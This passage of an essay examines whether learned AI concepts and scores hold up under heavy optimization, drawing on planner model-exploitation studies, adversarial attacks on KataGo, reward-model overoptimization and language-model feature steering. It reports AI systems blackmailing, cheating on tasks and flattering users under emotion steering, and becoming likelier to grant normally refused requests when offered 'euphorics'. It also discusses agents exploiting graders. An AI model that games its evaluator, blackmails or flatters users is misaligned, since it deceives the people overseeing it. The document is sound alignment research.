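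Less than a year later, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) showed in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* that more search can lower the predicted cost of a planner's best plan while making the plan less likely to work. They carried out the current best plan after every round of search. In a task called Wall, where an agent must go through a door between two rooms, 56% of the plans worked after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling during the standard 30 rounds. At round 10, about 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two plans was real, but by round 20 this had dropped to 44%.

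They then tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, and counted how often the final plan failed on a problem that an earlier plan had solved. In seven combinations this happened on 14% to 68% of such problems. In the other six it happened on at most 8%, and in two of those it never happened.

The world model's predicted cost didn't separate failing plans from working ones. Given one of each for Wall, it would pick out the failing plan 51% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Nearly all the failing plans' predicted endings were also as close to the training data as real pictures are, so a plan can fail badly even when its predicted ending looks realistic.

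The cause on Wall was an error in the training data. The agent moved two units in the pictures for each unit of action, but the stored positions recorded only one. When Tian and colleagues corrected the positions and trained the model further, the share of solved problems that the final plan lost fell from 52% to 5%. They give no such explanation for the other tasks.

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, separated the model's ability to judge plans from the effect of searching against it. From 300 saved positions of a simulated ant in a maze, they carried out eight plans from each of three sources and compared the results with the model's forecasts:

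| Source of the plans | Correlation between predicted and real ranking | Average underestimate of the real error | Real error of the plan the model picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long gradient search | −0.03 | 17.4 | 24.3 |
| Recorded actions from similar positions | 0.41 | 1.9 | 30.1 |
| A network trained to propose actions for a goal | 0.28 | 1.2 | 23.0 |

The same model was moderately good at ranking plans that had not been optimized against it, but useless at ranking plans produced by a long search. The searched plans still ended closer to the goal than the recorded ones, which had been made for other goals. The search had improved the plans before it began selecting ones that the model misjudged.

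Much larger models show the same mixture. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) turned a video generator with about 5 billion parameters into a world model for robot arms. It sometimes predicted a successful grasp where the real arm missed. They limited how far ahead the robot's policy (the network that chooses its actions) practiced inside the model, and updated the model with new data partway through. Average success on simulated tasks rose from 40.5% to 69.5%, compared with 50.9% for an earlier method that used its world model without these precautions. *WoVR+* (2026) compared two policies on three tasks before any training inside the world model. Their success rates in the model correlated at 0.97 with those on the real robot.

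Some exploitable errors are probably unavoidable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies the wrong way around. Let *J(π)* be the average total reward of policy *π* in the real world and *Ĵ(π)* the average that the model predicts. The model is exploitable if there are two policies with

*Ĵ(π) > Ĵ(π′)* but *J(π) < J(π′)*

If policies can change over time in any way, the only models that avoid this are those that rank every pair of policies correctly and those in degenerate cases where all policies have equal value. But the theorem shows only that a wrongly ranked pair exists. The loss from choosing the wrong policy might be tiny, and a real planner might never encounter that pair.

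### Superhuman Go programs that lose to bad players

Go provides a test with far more capable systems. KataGo, a program much stronger than any human, has a network that estimates its chance of winning from any position. It learned to do this by playing against itself and comparing its estimates with the results. Its concept of a winning position is therefore a forecast that has been tested in a huge number of games. When choosing a move, KataGo also looks ahead through many possible continuations. The rules are built in, so it never mispredicts what a move does to the board, but its estimate of how good the resulting position is can be wrong.

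Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent could query KataGo's network but not see its weights, and training it took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo stronger than the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move.

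The opponent played Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs, but it beat KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A Go expert on the research team learned the trick from game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

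KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense and two others:

- **Practice on known ring positions.** The improved KataGo never lost to the original opponent. After further training, the opponent won 92% of games using a slight variation of the same trick. That training took 8% as much computation as the defense.
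- **Nine rounds of attack and defense.** KataGo learned to beat nearly every opponent it had practiced against. A newly trained opponent then won 81% of games against it at 512 positions per move, using less than 5% of its training computation.
- **A different type of network.** KataGo uses a design common in image recognition, so the researchers trained a Go program with a transformer instead. Ring attacks beat it too. According to *Beyond the Board*, an opponent with some extra training won even when the program searched enough to play at a superhuman level.

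Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause. Both players in a practice game are copies of the same program, so if it misjudges rings, neither copy will exploit the other's mistake. Practice against a variety of opponents may help, but *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found in another two-player setting that it wasn't enough. A newly trained exploiter eventually beat every policy more than half the time.

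So a judgment can be a forecast that is clearly tested in every game and still be badly wrong about a shape that amateurs understand. The tests corrected only the errors that came up in them. This is strong evidence that predicting well does not guarantee that a concept is right everywhere.

The KataGo result is weaker evidence that an agent's own planning will find the errors, because an outside opponent found the rings and KataGo's own search did not lead to them in ordinary play. More search also made KataGo harder to beat, whereas it made the plans on Wall worse. This is probably because KataGo looks ahead with the true rules of Go, so deeper search replaces some of its guesses with facts. On Wall, every extra round of search relied on the same faulty model.

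### What the remedies achieve

Tian and colleagues tried several remedies on the same problems, using the cross-entropy method each time. The table gives the share of problems solved:

| Method | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain search, 30 rounds | 39% | 64% | 77% |
| Only actions within the range of the training data | 52% | 61% | 70% |
| Stopping the search early | 56% | 68% | 77% |
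| Penalty when five models disagree | 61% | – | – |
| Checking that planned actions fit the predicted states | 76% | 79% | 81% |
| Plain search with replanning | 88% | 70% | 85% |

An uncertainty penalty lowers a plan's score when several separately trained models make different predictions about it. This assumes that the predictions will agree where the models had plenty of training data and differ where they had little. But models trained on the same data can make the same mistake. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that such penalties track true error inconsistently. Average accuracy isn't a good guide to plan quality either. In *Learning from World Feedback* (2026), one model had eight times the prediction error of another but led to equally good plans.

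Another approach is to keep plans close to the model's training data. Limiting each action to a familiar range does little, because a plan can combine familiar actions in ways the model mispredicts. Janner and colleagues instead trained a diffusion model on whole sequences of states and actions, and sampled plans τ with probability proportional to *p(τ) × h(τ)*, where *p(τ)* measures how realistic the sequence is and *h(τ)* measures how well it serves the goal. The same combination of predictor and score keeps a steered image generator producing cats. Liu and colleagues used a network to propose plans like those in the recorded data, then used the world model to choose among them.

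The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that a strict limit on how far a planner can stray from the data throws away useful imagined experience, while a loose one lets in states that the model can't predict. An AI planning something unprecedented would have to accept a loose limit or give up the plan.

The check on planned actions is a version of Armstrong's hope that consistency would expose a fake. A small separate network estimates the total movement needed to get from one predicted state to the next. If the movement in the plan is different, the check penalizes the plan. This worked well on the planners that needed it, and raised one of them from 56% to 94%. But it appeared to hurt some planners that were already sound. One fell from 67% to 52%, so the check makes errors of its own.

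Replanning means carrying out part of a plan, looking at the result and planning again from there, which keeps forecasts short. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has about a 10% chance of going wrong within 10 steps and a 63% chance within 100. *Dream-MPC* (2026) replanned at every step in a task that involved swinging up a jointed pendulum, and found only small differences between predicted and real results. On Wall, replanning more than doubled the success rate, although the standard procedure there also stopped each search after 10 rounds. Replanning doesn't help when a mistake can't be undone.

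Engineers can also retrain the model on its failures. Agrawal and colleagues had limited success adding the results of the planner's bad plans to the training data, but did better with adversarial training on slightly altered states and actions. Their gradient planner then matched or beat the cross-entropy method in a tenth of the time.

### Wrong forecasts and wrong values

These remedies all improve the forecasts or make the planner rely on them less, but none changes how outcomes are scored. Suppose someone gives a robot arm the wrong goal picture, and the arm places the cube exactly where that picture shows it. The planner predicted a near-perfect score, and the real result gets one. More data, a second model or a fresh plan would not reveal the mistake, because the forecast was accurate.

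The same holds for an agent that values something in its world model. The agent doesn't use its utility function *U(s)* to update its beliefs, so no observation can count as evidence against that function. If the agent expects to build a million mannequins that it counts as flourishing people, and then sees a million mannequins, its prediction was right and it has nothing to correct.

The agent also has a motive to fix wrong forecasts but not a wrong idea of flourishing. Wrong forecasts make its plans fail by its own standards, while a wrong idea of flourishing doesn't, and replacing that idea would lead to futures that the agent now rates lower. A more capable agent should therefore have better forecasts, but not necessarily better values.

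*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* states this asymmetry mathematically. Whenever a wrong world model reverses the ranking of two policies, some wrong reward function would reverse it too, even with a perfect world model. But a wrong reward function can cause reversals that no wrong world model could. Suppose the right reward function gives a point for pressing the left button and a wrong one gives a point for pressing the right button. The reward doesn't depend on the consequences of pressing, so no error about them could account for the agent's choice, and better forecasts couldn't fix it.

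*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) reports a similar result in a small navigation task. A planner reached 94% of goals that were 25 steps away but only 26% of those 100 steps away. The fault was in the planner's objective, and the world model needed no improvement. The planner even did best over long distances with the least accurate of three versions of the model. The researchers could detect the problem because they measured success separately from the planner's objective.

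This weakens the case that model exploitation shows how an AI's values would become distorted. When a planner exploits errors in its model, its plan fails and it ends up on the wrong side of a wall. In Soares's scenario, the plan succeeds, and the AI knows what it is building and still prefers it. An AI able to rearrange matter on a large scale would already have to be good at avoiding model exploitation. The experiments are better evidence of what intensive search does to any learned score, and the concept of a person would be part of such a score.

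People can also object to an agent's values, retrain it or shut it down, so the world does provide some correction. But their objections change its values only if they still control its training or if the agent already cares about the objections.

### How far forecasting corrects "person"

The natural reply is that the AI also uses its concept of "person" to make predictions, which it corrects against what it observes. If it expects a mannequin to get thirsty and the mannequin never does, the concept should change, and the AI's preference should change with it.

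This reply is partly right, but an AI that discovers its mistake about thirst can repair its model in two ways. It can stop counting the mannequin as a person, or it can keep counting it as one and learn that people of this kind don't drink. Both repairs lead to the same predictions from then on. People often make the second kind, as when they learn that penguins can't fly but still call them birds.

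The more a substitute has in common with real people, the more likely a learner is to keep both in one category and add an exception, rather than separate them. If nearly every forecast about people fails for mannequins, a learner that favors simple models will put mannequins in their own category. If the substitute eats, talks and remembers yesterday but never wants to leave its room, the learner can keep it in the "person" category and add one exception. Forecasting therefore protects well against crude substitutes such as molecular smileys, but much less against substitutes that closely resemble people.

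The correction also has to reach the part of the AI that assigns value. That is likely if its preference uses the same variable as its forecasts, but the preference can use a different one. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) trained networks on chess games to predict the next move, and simultaneously trained some of them to report the position of the pieces. This extra training hardly reduced the networks' tendency to predict illegal moves. If a preference relied on a separate read-out like this, better forecasts might not correct it.

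Before building a mannequin, a capable AI would predict that the mannequin wouldn't drink, so the result wouldn't give it a prediction error to learn from. Its concept of a person would already have to be right from what it had learned from ordinary people and objects. KataGo still misjudged rings of stones after nine rounds of deliberate correction, which suggests that such learning can leave large gaps.

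An AI's concept of "flourishing" probably gets corrected less than its concept of "person". An AI can predict what people will eat, say and die of without determining whether their lives are going well, so it could be wrong about that and still get all of these predictions right.

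## What happens when abstract concepts in language models are pushed to extremes

Nobody can tell from a photograph whether the people in it are honest or flourishing. Language models learn concepts like these mostly from text. Researchers can push such concepts far beyond their ordinary range by searching for the text that activates a concept most, strengthening it directly inside the model, or repeatedly choosing the outputs that score highest on a learned standard of quality.

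### Text that maximizes a feature

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers. An internal feature is one of these numbers, or a direction in the space of such lists. The feature's activation measures how strongly the current text triggers it.

A search can't adjust a word slightly, as it can a pixel. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, adapted a method that attackers use to make chatbots produce objectionable content. It starts with 12 random tokens, uses the gradient to guess which single replacements would help, tries some of them and keeps the best. Each prompt *t* gets the score

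*L(t) = f(t) − λH(t)*

Here *f(t)* is the feature's activation and λ sets how much fluency counts. *H(t)* is the cross-entropy, the average of −log *p* over the tokens, where *p* is the probability a language model assigned to each token given the tokens before it. Ordinary 12-token passages from the model's training text average 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1, so a value above about 6 is unusual.

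One neuron in Pythia-12B, an open language model, responds to phrases that introduce examples. The search found prompts like these:

| End of the prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| "to a specific frequency, so for example" | 7.34 | 3.48 |
| "to the previous price (ie example, if" | 6.71 | 3.81 |
| "any percentage omissions, example f.ie." | 7.43 | 8.02 |
| "in percent apart used number (so for example" | 10.13 | 7.68 |

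The last prompt is nearly gibberish but still recognizably about examples. Several of the odder prompts combine phrases that a writer would use one at a time, such as "for example" and "i.e." Thompson and colleagues suspect that the neuron responds to any of several phrases, and responds more when a prompt contains more than one. The fooling images that repeated a baseball's red stitching worked in a similar way.

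This neuron was easier to interpret at its highest activations than in its middle range. Many unrelated prompts produced activations of up to 5, but those above 5 almost always involved examples. Another neuron was hard to interpret even at its highest activations, which occurred on numbered lists, words like "modules", and the word "depending".

In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) tested more systematically whether the prompts that activate a feature most strongly make sense. They used Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and got its features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations into thousands of directions, few of which are active at once. Three raters compared prompts for 60 features with an explanation of each feature and with real text that activates it, then gave scores from 1 (no pattern they could see) to 5 (an obvious pattern).

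The unconstrained search usually returned a jumble of languages, punctuation and word fragments, but prompts with higher activations tended to get better ratings (a correlation of 0.645). Prompts that activated the feature more strongly than the best real text were overwhelmingly interpretable. Adding a fluency penalty lowered the activations without noticeably improving the ratings. In this experiment, gibberish was often a sign that the search had got stuck before finding what the feature responds to. Cardoso and colleagues got better results by starting from text to which the model assigned high probability. When they maximized one feature for Marvel films and another for magnets together, the result included "Stark magnet", after the Marvel character Tony Stark.

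This is the opposite of what Soares's argument would suggest, but it doesn't refute him. The raters judged only whether they could see the pattern, and it is much easier for a text to show a pattern than to be a good example of a concept. A string of words for happiness, for instance, would obviously be about happiness without describing anyone who is happy. The raters could also see the researchers' explanations, and one rater was on the research team.

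A search over text also has fewer possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵⁶ possible 12-token prompts, compared with about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible color images 32 pixels on a side. And many of the features were narrow, such as one for the word "little" and similar terms. "Honesty" covers far more varied cases, so the input that maximizes it could be much stranger.

### Turning a feature up inside the model

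Steering skips the search for text. The researcher adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's internal state while it is working:

*h′ = h + av*

Here *h* is the list of numbers at some layer, *v* is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1, and *a* is the strength. In a 2024 demonstration, Anthropic researchers fixed a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its highest normal value in Claude 3 Sonnet. When asked about its physical form, the model said it was the bridge. It still wrote fluent sentences, but it brought the bridge into unrelated subjects. Later that year, Anthropic steered features related to social bias and found that strengths between about −5 and 5 on its scale had little effect on general test scores, while strengths outside that range lowered them.

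The strength at which a model breaks down depends on the feature, the layer and the model. But a large enough push will ruin any model's answers, for a reason that has little to do with the concept. Most language models rescale their internal state to a standard size before each step of processing. If *h* has length 100 and *v* is perpendicular to it, the original content makes up 100/√(100² + *a*²) of the rescaled state. That is 71% at a strength of 100 and only 10% at 1,000, where the model can barely use the text it was given. Incoherent output at such strengths is therefore poor evidence that the model's concept of a bridge, or of happiness, was distorted.

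Moderate steering is more revealing than extreme steering. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) reviews an Anthropic study of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sofroniew and colleagues collected stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. To get a direction for each emotion, they averaged the model's internal state while it read those stories and subtracted its average over the other stories. The main axis along which these directions varied correlated at 0.81 with how pleasant people rate the emotions, so the model had learned an arrangement of emotions close to the human one.

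Turning up the "desperate" direction made the model more likely to resort to blackmail and to cheat on tasks. Turning up the "loving" direction made it more sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. Few people would consider that more loving. The "loving" direction contains whatever tends to distinguish stories about loving characters from other stories, and that probably includes agreeableness. An AI optimizing for what this direction measures could go wrong well before reaching any extreme.

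The study also found that the model used one set of directions for the current speaker's emotions and another for the other party's, and that it reused both sets for the assistant, the user and characters in stories. A happy character in a novel would then satisfy a preference attached to "happy" alone about as well as a happy user would. This makes Byrnes's worry about films of flourishing people more concrete. The model presumably represents separately whether someone is fictional, so engineers could try to include that in the preference, but they would have to know it was missing.

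### Choosing the answer with the highest score

Companies often train language models with a reward model, which is trained on human judgments to score the language model's outputs. It usually learns from pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. Its concept of a good answer is abstract, but it learns from labels, as an image classifier does.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a search relies on such a score too heavily. Human judgments are expensive, so they let a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, then had a language model write *n* answers to a question and kept the one that the smaller model scored highest. The gold model's average score for the winners followed

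*R(d) = d(α − βd)*

The symbols mean the following:

- *R* is the true score, as judged by the gold model. An average answer from the starting model scores 0, and the unit is one standard deviation.
- *d* is the square root of the divergence from the starting model, which measures how much the selection changes the answers that come out.
- α describes how fast the true score rises at first.
- β describes how strongly further selection pulls it back down.

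The divergence depends only on *n*. If *u* is an answer's rank, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, choosing the best of *n* makes an answer at rank *u* come up *nu*^(*n*−1) times as often as before. The average logarithm of this factor, over the answers that win, is

*KL = log n − (n − 1)/n*

Suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.25, which are invented values:

| Answers to choose from, *n* | Divergence, KL | *d* | True score, *R* |
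|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0 |

The true score peaks at *d* = α/(2β), which here corresponds to choosing from about 148 answers. With 24 million, the chosen answer is no better than one picked at random, though its score from the small reward model is higher than with any smaller number. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

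As with planners, ordinary random errors would make selection wasteful but not harmful. Gao and colleagues therefore blame the harm mainly on features that stop indicating quality outside the training data. For instance, a reward model trained on comparisons that longer answers usually won may keep giving higher scores to longer answers even when the extra length no longer improves them.

Every candidate in this experiment is something the language model would write anyway. The decline therefore doesn't depend on gibberish, and requiring fluent text wouldn't prevent it. This counts against the hope that an AI would be safe if it chose only among realistic options, although 60,000 is a very large number of options for one question.

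### How much more data and larger models help

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so more selection was possible before the true score fell. More comparisons also helped, once there were more than about 2,000. Making the language model larger hardly changed the point at which the true score peaked. When Gao and colleagues trained the language model against the reward model instead of selecting among the language model's answers, the true score followed *d*(α − β log *d*), which also has a peak.

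Some newer methods train the language model on human preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits these methods too, using GPT-4's verdicts as the true score. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and smaller ones of 0.6 to 4 billion. They used up to 300,000 comparisons and asked how much improvement a given amount of data can support. In their simplified model, the true scores of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the improvement over the starting model is at most

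*σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})*

*K* is the limit on divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a question. The second term arises because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers and provide no information about the rest. If *p* is 1%, the ceiling is about 4.2σ with 300,000 comparisons and about 4.7σ with 3 million, so ten times as much data raises it by only 12%. In the experiments, this square-root-of-a-logarithm formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in gains.

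Aouad and colleagues recommend letting *K* grow in step with log(*pM*). In best-of-*n* selection, *K* is roughly log *n* − 1, so the number of answers to choose from should grow about in proportion to the number of comparisons. More data therefore makes it safe to search further, but there is always a limit.

Engineers can also collect new judgments during training, so that the reward model only has to be right about the answers the language model currently gives. Gao and colleagues estimated that replacing the reward model *k* times would add β*d* log *k* to the final score. They did not test this estimate, which assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that people still control the training.

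### The inputs that models like best

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the concept. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), Richard Ren and colleagues instead optimized for what the models themselves seem to prefer. They showed models two experiences, such as conversations with users, and asked which had made them happier. They then searched for text and images that models would choose in such comparisons, and called these "euphorics".

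The text is easy to read. The example for Qwen 2.5 72B, a Chinese open model, describes sunlight through leaves, children's laughter, fresh bread, a loved one's hand and bare feet on soft grass, then ends with near-synonyms such as "safe", "loved", "happy" and "content". Most people would recognize this as human happiness. Bare feet on grass would be an odd thing for a language model to enjoy, so the search may have found what the model has learned about human contentment. That would make the example more relevant to "flourishing" than to the model's welfare. The near-synonyms at the end resemble the prompts that combined "for example" with "i.e."

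The images are 256 pixels on a side and look like noise to people. The search adjusted the pixels directly by following the gradient. When the researchers asked models to describe the images, one described kittens and baby pandas, and another described a smiling woman holding a laughing baby. These are conventional happy subjects, but they weren't in the images. A model's concept of happiness can apparently be quite human even when the model can't reliably tell whether an image shows something happy.

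The two searches differed in method as well as subject matter, so they don't show that abstract concepts hold up under search while visual ones don't. A language model wrote the candidate texts and learned by trial and error to write ones that won, so it probably started with readable text, much as a steered image generator starts with realistic pictures. The pixel search had no such help. Fort and Whitaker's layered search might find recognizable pictures that these models score highly, and swapping tokens without a fluency constraint might find gibberish that they score just as highly.

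In contrived comparisons, models chose the readable text over saving a human life. The Center for AI Safety adds that models preferred such descriptions of cozy afternoons to curing cancer, and rated the worst inputs the Center found as worse than a large-scale nuclear war. It warns that blindly maximizing AI preferences is unlikely to produce what people want. The highest-scoring text was recognizable as happiness, but its score was far too high relative to other outcomes. An AI that weighed outcomes this way could neglect real people even if its idea of happiness were normal.

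It is less clear how much these preferences reflect an AI's values. One reason to take them seriously is that the images also raised the models' ratings of their own happiness and made their writing more cheerful, even though the search had used only the comparisons. *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* (Gioino, 2026) reports that models given repeated choices came to pick the option with a euphoric most of the time. When promised more euphorics, they also became more willing to grant requests they would normally refuse.

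Williams, however, argues that such tests don't separate pleasure from preference, value judgment or role-play. A model could call the sunny afternoon happier because people would call it that. Across 42 models, the comparisons and the models' direct ratings of their happiness correlated at only 0.47 on average, though more strongly in more capable models. Choosing between two descriptions in a prompt is also very different from planning to bring one of them about.

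### Seeing and reading in the same model

Other evidence suggests that perception is the weaker part of current systems. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, some in text and some with pictures. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual questions than with text and symbols.

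The 73% partly depends on the choice of questions, since Kelly and colleagues built the exam from ones that at least one model had failed. But other tests support the same conclusion. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models on visual tasks and attributed 53% to perception, 41% to inferring something the picture doesn't show directly, and only 5% to abstract reasoning. In *Lost in Perception* (2026), models that had misread a diagram often solved the problem once they received a correct description of it. That study did not include the leading closed models.

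Critics of the classifier analogy can reasonably argue that if models handle text more reliably than pictures, experiments on pictures may exaggerate how badly an AI would misjudge an abstract concept. Accuracy on ordinary examples also seems to help under search. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same error on new comparisons hold up about equally well against selection, whether they reached that error through size or through more data.

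Still, a search can find errors that a test misses. Even if a model answered all 544 questions correctly, and they were a random sample of some larger set, its error rate on that set could be as high as about 0.55% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, it would misjudge about 330 of 60,000 candidates. Most of these mistakes might be harmless, but the search can select a single bad answer that the model rates too highly. And even a model that answers every question about honesty correctly may use a cruder concept of honesty when choosing what to do.

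A more direct test would be to run a search like that of Cardoso and colleagues on a concept such as honesty. Raters would have to judge whether the text the search found was honest, not whether it was about honesty.

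## Whether values search for the maximum of a concept

Soares's argument depends on an AI searching for the most person-like thing, but an AI might only use its concept of a person to recognize people and think about them. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, developed this objection in essays from 2022. He argued that an agent's values guide its search for plans, and that the agent doesn't search for whatever would activate those values most strongly.

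### Values that steer a search

For Turner, valuing something means having many small habits of thought that influence decisions in the right situations. Someone who values candy might reach for it when they see it, set a goal of getting some when they are hungry, and salivate when they hear the word. Without the third habit, they would still value candy in the normal way. Similarly, a student who cares slightly more about grades and one who cares slightly more about learning will probably both do well at school. A value made of such habits can be imprecise without leading to disaster.

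Turner accepts that the brain circuits behind such a value would have strange maxima. If a scientist searched for the input that made someone's candy neurons fire fastest, the result would probably not be candy. But he denies that we can predict from this what the person will do, because people use those neurons to find candy and don't usually plan to make the neurons fire.

He contrasts this with a different kind of agent, using a story about a mother who wants her son to work hard. In one version, she gets him to care about working hard. In the other, she gets him to care about plans that she would rate as hard-working. At first the two boys behave alike. As the second boy grows smarter, he notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and that plans involving the teacher get slightly better ratings. Eventually he discovers that some meaningless scribbles on a blackboard would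 make her give a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. The scribbles are exactly what the second boy wants, but the first has no use for them because they don't get any work done.

Turner calls the second boy a grader-optimizer, someone whose main or only goal is to get a high output from a procedure that evaluates plans. The procedure can be hypothetical, such as the rating Albert Einstein would give a plan after thinking about it for a while. Turner expects this design to fail even for a goal as simple as planting flowers, and he is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that can withstand an agent as capable as the one it grades. But an agent can use a grader without being a grader-optimizer. For example, someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is still trying to have a good day.

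Turner also relies on the fact that capable agents can think about their own thinking. Suppose that an AI values diamonds and is deciding whether to think about better ways to make them or to imagine in detail a superintelligence built to persuade it that some useless plan makes diamonds. It can predict that imagining the superintelligence would lead it to favor a plan that yields few diamonds, so it has a reason not to. Similarly, a man who is kind everywhere except in one vacation home, where he loses his temper, can stay away from that house.

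Such an agent can still make mistakes. A boy who wants to work harder might read some popular neuroscience and ask a friend to operate on his brain. Turner claims only that the boy isn't looking for such mistakes. He also describes a case that fits this claim less well, in which a taste for luxury leads someone to think of a gold laptop as good for the economy, so that their wish to help people supports buying it. Here one value does exploit the weaknesses of another in the same mind. Turner thinks a smart enough agent would get its values to cooperate, but he doesn't show that it would.

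### A loophole that only the designer sees

Byrnes replied that Turner's argument applies mainly to simple, fixed graders that face an enormous number of possible plans. He said a grader could instead compare each plan with a billion remembered patterns, so that losing a few would matter as little as losing one habit about candy. It could also keep learning, and it could give a plan a lower score for seeming sketchy even if the predicted result was excellent. Turner said his own unclear writing had caused part of the disagreement, and clarified that he objects to agents whose main or only aim is the grader's output.

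Byrnes's other reply matters more for the concept of a person. Suppose a programmer wants diamonds and trains an AI that values diamonds as the AI understands them. The AI then finds some cheap material that fits its concept but not the programmer's. The programmer thinks the AI has exploited a loophole, while the AI thinks it has found a brilliant way to make a lot of diamonds. The AI won't find a mistake by examining its own thinking, because nothing has fooled it.

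Turner answers that having different values doesn't make one agent an adversary of the other. A child who likes mocha isn't searching for ways mocha differs from his father's latte. If one person is fanatical about pink diamonds and another about white ones, superintelligent versions of both would make diamonds. Turner is right about the motive, but his examples favor his case. Each fanatic would accept the other's favorite because a pink diamond is a diamond by anyone's standard, whereas we would not accept Yudkowsky's mannequins. Turner gives good reasons to think that an AI that values people wouldn't trick itself, but he doesn't rule out an AI that knowingly counts mannequins as people.

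### Planners that find errors without wanting to

Other critics argued that the agent's motive hardly matters. As model exploitation shows, an agent that picks the plan it rates highest tends to pick one it overrates, whether or not anyone intended that.

An online debate about this used the invented example of "liemonds", which are much easier to make than diamonds and which the AI's values fail to tell apart from them. One participant defended Turner's view, arguing that the AI would use its planner to find ways to get diamonds rather than ways to get the highest possible rating. It would read about diamonds, visit jewelers and study geology. These steps would lead to diamonds, since making liemonds takes a different process that the AI would have no reason to look into. The participant added that each success would strengthen the habits that led to real diamonds.

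The critic thought this underestimated how inventive a capable agent is. Someone who values saving lives might think of freezing people's heads so that a computer could later simulate their minds. Human evolution didn't prepare anyone for this idea, and a person can reach it just by thinking hard about how to save lives, without looking for a loophole in the concept of a life. Some people would embrace it, while others would say it saves nobody.

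Turner's sketch of an agent gives the critic some support. He wrote it as a short computer program and warned that it left a lot out. The agent starts with a plan to do nothing. Its world model generates five possible changes, and the agent adopts the first one predicted to lead to more diamonds. It repeats this until it can't find an improvement. The program therefore moves toward higher ratings, as the search for a fooling image does, although its steps are sensible changes to a plan instead of changes to pixels. Such steps add up quickly, since twenty rounds that each rule out half of the remaining possibilities leave about one in a million.

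So the agent's motive rules out less than Turner suggests. It keeps the agent from deliberately studying its own weak spots, which is probably the fastest way to find them. An ordinary search may still find them, depending on which plans the world model generates, how long the search runs and how large the errors can get.

### How much the size of rare errors matters

*U = V + X* is a simple way to describe an imperfect score. Here *V* is a plan's true value, *X* is the error and *U* is the score the agent sees. Suppose that *V* and *X* are independent, that both average 0, and that *V* follows a standard bell curve. The agent draws some plans at random and chooses the one with the highest score. The table shows the average true value of its choice for two kinds of error:

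| Plans to choose from | No error | Bell-curve error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 0.04 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 0.004 |

In the third column, the error follows the same bell curve as the true value. The best of a million draws from a standard bell curve averages 4.86. Adding two independent bell curves multiplies the spread by √2, so the winning score is about 4.86 × 1.41 ≈ 6.9. On average, half of that score is error and half is true value, about 3.4. The plan is still far better than an ordinary one, and a longer search would find a better one.

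In the last column, the error follows a distribution called Student's t with two degrees of freedom. It looks much like a bell curve near zero, but large errors are far more common. The chance of an error above 10 is about 1 in 200, compared with less than 1 in 10²³ for the bell curve. A little selection still helps, and the plan chosen from ten is worth 0.7. But the plan chosen from a million is barely better than one picked at random.

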